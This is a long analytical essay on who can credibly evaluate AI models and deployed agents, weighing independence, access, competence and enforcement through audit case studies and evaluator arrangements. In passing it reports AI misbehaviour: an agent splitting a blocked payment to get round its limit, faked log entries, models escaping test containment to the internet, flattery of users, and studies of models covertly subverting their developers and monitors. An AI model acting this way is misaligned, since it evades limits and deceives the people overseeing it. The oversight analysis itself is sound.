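1. A company has an interest in how an evaluation of its agent turns out.
2. That interest can bias what the company tests and reports.
3. An outside evaluator doesn't share the interest.
4. An outside evaluator can see enough to judge the agent.

A company could reply that it mainly wants accurate results. If its refund agents overpay customers, it loses money, so it wants to find the fault before anyone else does. That is a good reason to expect honest internal testing, at least for faults that cost the company money, but a weaker reason to expect honest publication, because the company can fix the fault without telling anyone how many refunds went wrong.

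The company can mislead people without publishing a false number, even if its testers are professionals and publishing false results would be a serious legal risk. It could test 1,000 refunds that are all below the payment limit, and truthfully report that the agents never split a payment. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that developers of the most capable models largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. The paper doesn't measure how often this control biases results, and developers do sometimes publish unflattering ones, as OpenAI did about Astra's monitorability.

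The weakest premise is that outside evaluators have no stake in the result. An evaluator may want another contract or early access to the next model, and one who depends on donations may benefit from alarming findings. The best reply is that a developer will always have a stake in its own product, whereas an outsider's interests depend on arrangements that people can change. For example, someone other than the developer can choose and pay the evaluator.

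Insiders know the agent better than outside evaluators do, and they can read confidential records. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, presents outside assessment as a supplement to internal testing, for use "where appropriate" (*FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments*, 2025). Internal teams probably should test first, but their greater knowledge is a reason to give outsiders more access. Confidentiality is a manageable problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under controlled terms.

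The premises about the company are therefore fairly safe, while those about the outsider are true only under suitable arrangements.

### Four conditions that can fail separately

A credible evaluator needs:

- *Independence:* her income doesn't depend on the result, she chooses the questions, and she can publish the answers without the company's permission.
- *Access:* she can get the records, systems and time that her questions require.
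- *Competence:* she can draw the right conclusions from what she gets.
- *Authority:* she, or someone who receives her report, can compel the company to produce evidence or act on the findings.

Independence, access, competence and enforcement power can each be missing even when the other three are present. A skilled auditor with full access and a regulator's backing may still describe agent B's split payment as "two instalments" if the refund company provides half her income. An independent auditor may have the power to demand every record, but she can't obtain a record of the blocked payment if the software never made one. A less competent auditor may see no block in the log and report compliance. And if a good auditor proves that B broke the rule but nobody can make the company respond, it may leave the agents unchanged.

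An evaluator can also be only partly independent. One funded by a foundation may still have to use the company's list of tests, or let it remove passages from her report. Kalkar and colleagues report tensions over publication even in the arrangements for embedded evaluators that two developers promised in September 2026. Evaluators also need to keep some things secret, as *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues. If the refund company can read the auditor's test cases in advance, it can prepare the agents for exactly those cases.

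Readers can partly judge an evaluator's credibility if the audit report contains the right details. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that audit reports disclose how the company selected the auditor, any conflicts of interest, how the auditor was paid, and what access, computing power and time the auditor had. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to discount the result, though it doesn't remove a conflict of interest.

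Competence is hard to certify because the methods are still developing. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explains that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, Kenya and the US, has refocused on strengthening the science of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues expect that some auditors will have to subcontract or form consortia to cover all the necessary subjects. For agent records, a direct test would be more informative than a certificate. For example, someone could plant 50 violations in a set of logs and publish how many the evaluator found.

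A lack of authority can also undermine independence, because an evaluator who could lose her access after a critical report has a reason to soften it. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Deb Raji, who has audited AI systems, listed obstacles she had met, including weak accountability of the audited party and a lack of protection against retaliation.

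### An experiment on who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on independence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories with a high potential to pollute have had to hire and pay private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed technical degrees, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some samples.

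Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator for two years. Their sample contained 473 plants. A random draw put 233 of them in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
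- Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. The median delay was ten days.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, an air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 28.8 percentage points higher in the audits than in the repeat readings. The new system cut that gap by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the new system.

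Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this to how the regulator applied penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. More honest reports seem to have changed plants' behavior mainly where the regulator was likely to impose penalties, which is good evidence that authority matters separately from independence.

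The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, expecting the parts to depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor, and an auditor who wasn't randomly assigned would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise that change.

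Duflo and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs in several ways. The auditors in Gujarat could take their own samples, while an examiner of agents often has to read a log the company wrote. A technician can measure the same chimney again ten days later, but by then an agent may be running on a new model. Repeat checks would work well for questions with a definite answer, such as whether a payment exceeded the approved sum, but less well for deciding which step caused a failure, since experts disagree about that. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but Brundage and colleagues think the supply of AI auditors still has to grow quickly.

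Plants knew the audit dates in advance and could run more cleanly on those days. This weakness would probably carry over to AI, since a company that knew when its auditor was coming could switch on fuller logging for the week.

The experiment is strong evidence that audits can become nearly worthless when companies choose and pay their auditors, even when the rules provide for certification and penalties. It is weaker evidence that the same remedy would work for AI. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar remedy, in which leading developers pay into a common fund and the Frontier Model Forum brings the first contributors together. Each report would then depend less on payment from the developer it covers. But the Forum represents developers, who share an interest in mild findings, so someone else should choose the evaluators. Brundage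 and colleagues would also require disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

### How much access is enough

The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets standards for outside evaluations, published a minimum standard called AEF-1 in December 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) summarises its conditions. Evaluators need at least open-ended access to query the model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore and refine their tests, and enough time to be thorough. AEF-1 also covers some aspects of independence, because it requires evaluators to control the scope, methods and presentation of the results.

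How much access an evaluator needs depends on the question, and AEF-1 doesn't specify which kind of access each question requires. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice similarly calls for "appropriate" access without defining it concretely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access and match them to phrases in the Code. This matching is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

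| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: queries and outputs, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates or low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as the probabilities of possible next tokens | Substantial | "State of the art" | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full internals and the ability to retrain the model | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step changes, or release decisions that depend on the result |

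Evaluators also need enough time. Outside evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo and AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In that time, an evaluator can run tests it has already prepared but can hardly design new ones or investigate a strange result.

Developers have reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who can switch off a model's safeguards could misuse the model or leak ways around them, and supervising her takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest controlled interfaces that allow some internal tests without handing over the model itself, along with temporary accounts, confidentiality agreements and a dedicated contact person. These precautions are ordinary in other industries, so they are a good solution for most tests. For the deepest access, some of the technical tools for protecting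 secrets are still too slow or cumbersome to use reliably at scale.

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which classify audits by how much confidence their conclusions deserve. At AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their conclusions.

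Deep access doesn't guarantee high assurance. The Hugging Face investigators read raw reasoning and interviewed staff, but OpenAI ran the searches of its own systems, so they couldn't have ruled out that the company withheld something. An evaluator with white-box access has a similar problem if she can't confirm that the model she tested is the one customers use.

The four levels are a useful way to state how much an auditor had to take on trust. The recommendation to expand auditing deserves a little caution, because several of the paper's contributors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo, that evaluate AI and could gain from more demand for audits.

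### What examining a deployed agent requires

Charnock and colleagues wrote their levels for tests of dangerous capabilities before a model's release, and Brundage and colleagues wrote theirs for audits of frontier developers. The refund company does not develop or release models. Even with complete access to the model behind its agents, an examiner could not tell whether the guardrail limited total payments or only individual ones. The examiner also needs things that the deployer usually controls.

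| What she needs | What it would let her check |
|---|---|
| Production logs, from which she draws her own sample | Whether payments exceeded the sums approved |
| The tool permissions in force | Whether agent A could call the payment tool |
| The deployer's settings | Whether the limit covered totals, and which logging options were on |
| The right to seed test actions | Whether a blocked payment appears in the log |

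The evaluator should draw the sample herself because the company could otherwise leave out the runs that matter, perhaps without meaning to. She also needs past versions of the permissions and settings. If the company tightened the limit after the complaint, the current settings would show a stricter limit than the one that applied on the day of the refund.

Seeded actions are the closest equivalent to Gujarat's unannounced visits. The company's senior managers would have to agree to them, but the staff who run the agents shouldn't know which customers are fictitious. The examiner would also need a way to cancel any payment that went through by mistake.

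Kalkar and colleagues argue that findings should apply only within a stated boundary. The evaluation record would name the system's version, tools, integrations, permitted uses and users, the decisions left to people, the controls in scope and anything the evaluator didn't examine. A good result for the refund agents would then not apply to another company that uses the same model with different permissions, or to the same company after a major update.

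This would be expensive if every deployment needed a full examination. Kalkar and colleagues would limit independent checks to uses where the potential harm justifies them. In their example, a model drafts emails and screens job applicants, and only the screening may need a check. But the email that disclosed a customer's data suggests that drafting can also cause harm, so the decision to require a check should depend on what data and tools the agent can access.

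Kalkar and colleagues point out that deployers using another firm's AI rarely have the information from its developer that a proper evaluation requires. An examiner may therefore need agreements with both the deployer and the developer, and either could delay her work.

### Who controls the test's infrastructure

An evaluator who takes no money from the developer may still depend on someone else's computers, data or model access. Adan and colleagues study this dependence with a framework called PAAI, for Power, Access, Adequacy and Independence. Power covers who designs a test and who controls the infrastructure it runs on. Access covers the terms on which the evaluator can use that infrastructure, and adequacy is whether the infrastructure is good enough for the purpose. Independence is whether the evaluator can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue the work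 without anyone else's approval.

Three researchers used the framework to classify 12 African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They worked from public documents and settled their disagreements by discussion. The table shows the eight projects in which African participants helped evaluate models.

| Who designed the test | Who controlled the infrastructure | Projects | Independence of the African participants |
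|---|---|---|---|
| African team | African team | Sunbird AI, SAfriSenti | High |
| African team | Partly the African team | Lelapa AI | Partial |
| African team | Others | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Shared | Others | Kenya's part in a joint test of agents | Minimal |
| Others | Others | Kenya's part in a joint multilingual test | None |

Of the other four projects, two had no African author in a design or analysis role, and two were critiques or reviews that ran no models.

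Teams that designed a test but didn't control its infrastructure were at most partly independent. AfroBench, for example, covered 64 African languages but relied on temporary credits from two providers. Control didn't always require much money. SAfriSenti had no outside funding and used its institution's own hardware and some paid cloud services.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions partly guarantee this result, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for a statistical conclusion. The study is more useful as a description of how an evaluator can write every question in a test and still be unable to rerun it when a new model comes out. None of the eight projects in the table documented all of AEF-1's minimum conditions, although Adan and colleagues suspect that few academic evaluations would.

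The paper then examines three joint tests by the international network of government AI institutes, to see whether the pattern was simply due to scarce resources in Africa. In every test, the institutes that led the work also ran the models. In the July 2025 test of agents, Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. Canada, a rich country, also had no documented role in running models in any of the tests, so national income can't be the whole explanation. The records don't show whether Canada or Kenya chose this division of work, and either may have had an unreported role.

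The division may have affected the quality of the results. Automated scoring in the agent test was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan researchers were well placed to notice errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues can't show that the division caused the errors. They recommend that each participant get direct access to models and computing power, lead at least one part of the test, and be free to publish separately.

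Evaluators in rich countries can be dependent in similar ways. The Hugging Face investigators used an OpenAI model to analyse OpenAI's transcripts, and for a time AISI had to do much the same with Astra's reasoning. An examiner of a deployed agent can't own the company's live system, so she will always depend on it somewhat. She can reduce that dependence by storing her own copy of the logs, checking their hashes against those an outside witness holds, and analysing the logs with a model and computers that the company doesn't control.

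## Which bodies could carry out the evaluations

No existing body combines independence, access, competence and authority. Developers know their own agents best but have the strongest interest in a favorable result. A regulator can fine a company but may have no staff who can read an agent's log. It therefore makes more sense to divide the work among several bodies than to look for one that could do all of it.

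### Developers' own teams

Developers still do much of the testing themselves, and they can start earlier than an outsider who arrives a week before launch. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that an internal team can find weaknesses during training and change the safeguards before release.

Internal teams sometimes publish findings that embarrass their employer. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months its filters against requests for help with biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). An outsider could hardly have discovered the gap without the company's internal records. But Anthropic also decided when to tell the public, and did so about four months after the gap closed.

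Competitors have similar expertise and more reason to look for faults. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's models with some safeguards relaxed. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, several OpenAI models were fairly willing to help with misuse such as drug synthesis, while Anthropic's models were more cautious but regularly flattered users. Anthropic soon withdrew OpenAI's access in a dispute over terms of use that both companies said was unrelated to the tests. Regular oversight can't depend on two rivals staying on good terms, and both also benefit if the public believes AI companies are careful.

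The Frontier Model Forum describes three roles for outside assessors. In *confirmation*, they check the developer's work, for example by repeating a test in which a model fell just below a danger threshold. In *robustness* assessments, they choose their own methods or try to break the safeguards. In *supplementation*, they lend the developer staff or expertise that it lacks. When a company announces that a third party "assessed" its model, it helps to know which role the assessor played, because one who only supplemented the internal team hasn't checked that team's conclusions.

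The Forum describes a system in which developers decide when and how deeply to involve outsiders. It fairly points out that few organisations can do this work well. But the developers it represents would face more assessments, and less convenient ones, if someone else decided.

### Non-profit evaluators

An outside evaluation is most convincing when it reaches a conclusion the developer didn't want. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR read the section making this argument, along with non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

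METR then wrote an updated review that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. It published both versions with an appendix on the differences, and recommended the original to readers (METR, 2026). Publishing both versions is an unusually good way to handle a company's reply, because anyone can compare the verdict before and after it. The review is strong evidence that a non-profit with privileged access can still criticise a developer. It shows that Anthropic's argument was inadequate, not that the risk was high, and METR had no power to require a better argument.

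Funding is a harder problem. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups in a field of mostly non-profit evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". An evaluator that refuses developers' money depends on donors and still needs access to the developers' models.

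Evaluation methods are also immature. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to get results that apply outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that each step from a model to a system to several agents adds new sources of variation. METR and Apollo have mainly tested models and developers' internal agents, so their record gives little evidence of how well they would audit a company's refund agents.

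### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. These *embedded evaluators* would have nearly the same access as employees. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* explains that someone who can watch training and talk to staff may be able to tell whether an incident was an isolated failure or part of a wider problem. The Hugging Face investigation supports this, because the investigators discovered the faked entries only once they had fuller transcripts.

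The main objection is that working closely with a developer makes an evaluator more dependent on it. Kalkar and colleagues cite research finding that many evaluators and developers' staff already belong to the same social networks and have similar ideas about AI risk. People who think alike may overlook the same things, and an evaluator who works beside the developer's staff every day may find it harder to disagree with them.

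#### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

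Accenture has the staff for a large evaluation, and Anthropic says it is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. But a critical report could put at risk both Accenture's evaluation contract and the rest of its partnership with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. The pollution audits in Gujarat are a good reason to take that seriously, although those auditors depended on much smaller fees.

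#### The dispute over publication

Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

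Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, conclusions and publications. It reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

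Both companies have legitimate secrets, and they worry that an evaluator's staff could take them to a rival. The talks covered possible precautions, such as having employees observe the evaluators or barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, if a company trains its agents with a reward that encourages them to split blocked payments, the details of that reward are commercially valuable, but a reader would need them to understand the fault.

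OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October made this more worrying. The company said they had violated its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If staff believed that talking to evaluators was dangerous, interviews would be less useful, even if the belief was mistaken.

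#### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines the assessors' own announcements with details from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

| Assessor | Work | Main limits |
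|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the staff they can approach and can withhold information for security, technical or commercial reasons |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
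| Transluce | Six weeks on site, reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo Research's terms are the most informative. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions, including whether models attempt subversion when OpenAI uses them internally and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind those attempts. Apollo can also publicly explain the limits on its work, a right it calls "meta-transparency".

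thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

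These rights let readers see that something is missing, but not what it is. Suppose an employee told Apollo that a monitor had been off for a week, and Apollo found no other evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, readers would learn that OpenAI had refused an attestation and how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions, but they might never learn about the monitor.

Critics generally agree that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes the interview and OpenAI's reply that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and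 that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Mother Jones is harsher, but its article discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors and still concludes that OpenAI hasn't kept the promise, which seems the fairest reading. Four months inside a company with access to unreleased models is far better than a two-day visit. It isn't what an employee gets, and the company can still decide whom the evaluators meet.

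Embedded evaluation would also have done little for the customer with the disputed refund, because the evaluator works inside the developer and the refund company holds most of the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues worry that as embedded evaluation becomes normal, people will come to see independent evaluation as mainly serving developers.

### Private auditors and their record

A company that wants an independent check on its own agents today will probably hire a private firm. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators* interviews people who work in this market. One of them, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, says that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". He calls agents the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many situations. If the client hasn't built the means to repeat a test, an auditor may have to examine small components one at a time and then judge whether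 the whole system is probably safe.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says she always has to work out with the client what "good" means. This may produce a sensible test for that client, but it lets the client help set its own standard, and nobody can compare the results with another firm's. Fathom promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private bodies that check AI systems against set criteria, and the people it interviewed sell evaluations. All of them could gain from the accreditation they recommend. But auditors have little reason to exaggerate how hard it is to identify a competent auditor.

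IVOs have almost no record to judge, because the state laws that create them date from 2026. Older private audit regimes offer better evidence.

#### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year. They must post the results and tell applicants about the tool. The main measure is the *impact ratio*, the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group that the tool selects most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign.

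In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer can decide for itself whether its tool falls under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

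Nearly all the audits that employers did post had ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them, or stopped using the tool. The study can't separate these explanations.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city agency responsible had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The mandate to buy private audits therefore achieved little, because companies could decide whether it covered them and the regulator rarely noticed if they were wrong.

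#### Financial audits

Financial auditing has a stronger overseer. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that inspects and can penalise the auditors of public companies. The audited companies must pay fees that fund the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal regulator, approves its budget.

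PCAOB staff reported that in 46% of the audits they inspected in 2023, and 39% in 2024, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate among all audits is probably lower, and poor evidence doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The figures show how much inspectors can find even in a profession with licences, detailed standards and decades of practice, none of which AI auditing has yet.

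The fees pay for the inspectors. Each company still chooses and pays its own auditor, so the financial model leaves the basic conflict of interest in place and relies on inspection to limit the damage.

Credit rating agencies show the harm that conflict can do. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another. Government designation didn't stop the agencies from giving top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages.

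### Who should oversee and pay the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a private market of commercial and non-profit auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This overseer would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would give final approval to its standards. They think governments alone may lack the expertise, capacity and speed to maintain high standards. They also recommend that governments require audits of the companies they buy from.

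The proposal's contributors from METR, Apollo, an AI insurance company and the testing firm UL Solutions could all benefit from a larger audit market. Brundage and colleagues also don't specify who should pay for the audits, saying only that people should urgently explore alternatives to payment by the audited company.

Kalkar and colleagues argue that current and proposed US laws concentrate on the developers of the most capable models and on catastrophic risks, although most organisations only use AI that others built. A bank or school needs to know how a system works with its own customers, staff and data, which can't be learned from a test of the underlying model. In the refund case, for example, the main faults lay outside the model.

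To pay for the work, Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund. For the refund company, it would work roughly like this:

1. The company pays a fee that depends on its size and the complexity of the evaluation.
2. An independent fund administrator invites bids from IVOs that are qualified for this kind of system. Each submits a plan with the question, methods, system version and evidence it needs.
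3. A committee chooses among the technically adequate bids. The company can object to an IVO because of a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but can't choose one itself.
4. If the company refuses to hand over its logs, an arbitrator decides whether it must.
5. The administrator pays the IVO for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it concludes.
6. The company and the oversight body get the full report. The public gets a statement of the scope, result and limitations.

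"Insufficient evidence" would be a valid result, so a company couldn't pass by keeping a poor log.

The oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with high-stakes ones and any that drew credible complaints. IVOs couldn't sell advice on fixing problems to the companies they evaluate, because an auditor who hopes for a consulting contract has a reason to be lenient.

Contributions to the fund have to be compulsory because voluntary contributions can stop. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts. Meta put an initial $130 million into a separate trust, and the trust holds the members' contracts, but the board still relies on Meta for more money. Drug regulation is closer to what they want. Pharmaceutical companies pay fees that help fund the US drug regulator's review of their trials, and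 the regulator decides whether to approve the product.

Pooled payment follows the most important lesson from Gujarat and is the best of these proposals on independence, but it has serious weaknesses. Most of the necessary institutions don't exist, and the fund needs legislation. An administrator under industry influence could damage every evaluation, whereas a lenient private auditor damages only its own. Placing the fund inside the body that designates IVOs, even with separate governance, makes this risk a little worse.

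The cost could also be high for small deployers. Kalkar and colleagues propose evaluating only the riskier uses, but then somebody has to decide which uses are riskier, and New York's experience suggests the deployer shouldn't be the one to decide.

Chowdhury and the paper's three other authors all work for organisations involved in evaluation, so their own interests are fairly clear. Two of them run a project that develops methods for testing AI in real-world use, the kind of evaluation the paper proposes expanding. These interests don't weaken the argument about the refund agents, but they are a reason to ask for evidence that such evaluations find enough faults to justify their cost.

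### Government institutes and regulators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes in other industries to decide which AI evaluations governments should run themselves. Its three-step logic is based on how severe the risks are, how sensitive the information is, and how much it costs to verify a company's claims. Where all three are high, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly, especially in safety tests that need access to a model's internals. Private auditors under public oversight could handle governance audits, security audits, and tests that only query a model.

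Under this logic, a private auditor could examine the refund agents, while a government institute should test whether a new model could help someone build a weapon. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction the size of the EU or the US might need hundreds of staff. Stein's co-author Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, also contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*, so support for public evaluation and support for private evaluation are not really opposed. The disagreement is mostly about which tests are too sensitive to leave to a market.

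AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already do some of this work. Neither has to win developers as clients, and governments can give them classified information about weapons, which private testers lack. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits their tests with concrete improvements to the company's systems. That is the developer's own account, but AISI's published findings on Astra's reasoning are independent evidence of AISI's competence.

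The institutes have much less authority than their official status suggests. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements, which a developer can presumably decline to renew. A government institute can also lose funding or change direction after an election, which Kalkar and colleagues give as a reason to consider keeping the oversight body outside government.

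Evaluators of capable agents have to contain them as well as measure them, and even strong technical teams can have trouble with containment. OpenAI has reported incidents in which its models accessed the public internet during cyber evaluations run by other organizations. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access to make its test realistic, while Irregular, a private testing firm, had meant to isolate its tests.

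Unlike the institutes, regulators and prosecutors can use lawsuits to force a company to produce evidence it would never give an evaluator voluntarily. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court has yet to test these allegations.

But legal power doesn't help an evaluator who can't get the evidence. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's state auditor asked the unemployment agency for data about its algorithmic system. The agency relied on an outside developer for this data and failed to supply it completely, credibly or on time, which delayed later audits. A company that rents AI agents and can't get their logs from the supplier is in much the same position.

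A regulator that lacks expertise can require a review by an outside expert. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority, for example, can require a "skilled person" to review a financial firm at the firm's expense. An AI regulator that had the same power and chose the reviewer itself could send an expert to examine the refund company's logs without first hiring hundreds of staff.

### Deployers and insurers

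The refund company already holds its agents' logs, so it is best placed to run routine checks, such as comparing payments with approvals every day. It can also switch off a faulty agent immediately. Fathom found sophisticated companies doing impressive work of this kind, but largely from scratch and without shared standards.

A deployer has a conflict of interest when it evaluates its own conduct, just as a developer does when it evaluates its own model. But a deployer can be a demanding judge of the developer, because it loses money if the agent overpays customers. A large deployer could require logging and outside testing in its contract, though a small one usually has to accept the developer's terms.

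Insurers have a commercial reason to want accurate evidence, since an insurer that underestimates a risk will pay more in claims than it expected. They could charge less to cover an agent with separate credentials and a protected log, or refuse to cover an agent without them. They haven't yet shown that they will do this for AI. Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers have asked governments for decisions about excluding AI risks from their policies, and an insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to measure it.

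An insurer also has little interest in harms that nobody can claim for. If the refund agents disclosed a customer's data and he never found out, the insurer would lose nothing.

### Academics, journalists and other outsiders

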